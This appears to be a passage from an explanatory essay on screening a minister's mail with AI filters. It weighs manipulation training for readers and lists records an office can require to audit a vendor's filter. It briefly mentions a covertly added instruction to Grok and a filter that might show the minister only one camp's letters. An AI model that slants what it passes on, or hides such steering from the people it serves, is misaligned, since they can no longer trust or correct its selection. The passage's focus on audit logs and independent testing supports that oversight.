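Critics object that such training may only make people more suspicious. Suppose that before training, people call 60% of manipulative messages and 30% of fair ones manipulative, and that afterwards the figures are 75% and 45%. They are hardly any better at telling the two kinds apart, but a test that used only manipulative messages would show an improvement. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on online games that teach players how fake news works, and found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any headline false, including true ones.

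Defenders have answered with more data. A 2025 analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues pooled 33 inoculation experiments and found that the training improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable items without making them more suspicious overall. The two analyses cover different sets of experiments, and the larger one deserves more weight. Because of the earlier criticism, though, a test of any training the office buys still has to include fair letters, and it should count how many of them the trained reader now distrusts.

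Training has advantages over a filter. It withholds nothing, no company can update it overnight, and the minister makes every judgment. It works best against tactics that are visible on the page, such as the false choice "close the plant or wait for the next Chernobyl". It would do little about Message B, because no amount of skill reveals a fact that the letter omits. Training also can't choose which twenty letters the minister reads. An office with hundreds of letters will still use software for that, and even a trained minister depends on its selection, which could include only one camp's letters.

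### What a principal can demand

A principal can't inspect a model's inner workings, but can insist on records that make a slanted filter hard to hide. The minister's office could put these into the contract before the first letter arrives:

- The full rule in writing, including the instructions that the vendor gives the model, with the date and author of every change. An entry in such a log would have exposed the Grok instruction on the day somebody added it.
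- A log of every letter that the filter withheld, labelled or ranked too low for the minister to see, with the passage and the cue responsible.
- The original of every letter, one click from its summary, for as long as the decision is open.
- Flip test results and error rates for each camp, from a tester whom the vendor doesn't pay and whom both camps accept.
- A switch that turns the filter off and delivers the mail in random order.

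Vendors may object that manipulators will read a published rule and write around it. This is a fair concern about cues such as loaded language, but a much weaker one about a rule against invented deadlines or false identities, because manipulators can get around that rule only by giving up those tactics. A vendor that needs to keep part of its detector secret can show that part to the independent tester.

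The log is useful only if somebody reads it. If the filter had held back the 585 letters in the earlier example, the minister could ask for 20 at random and read them in an afternoon, without anyone having to go through them all. On average, about 17 would be ordinary letters from people who had done nothing wrong.
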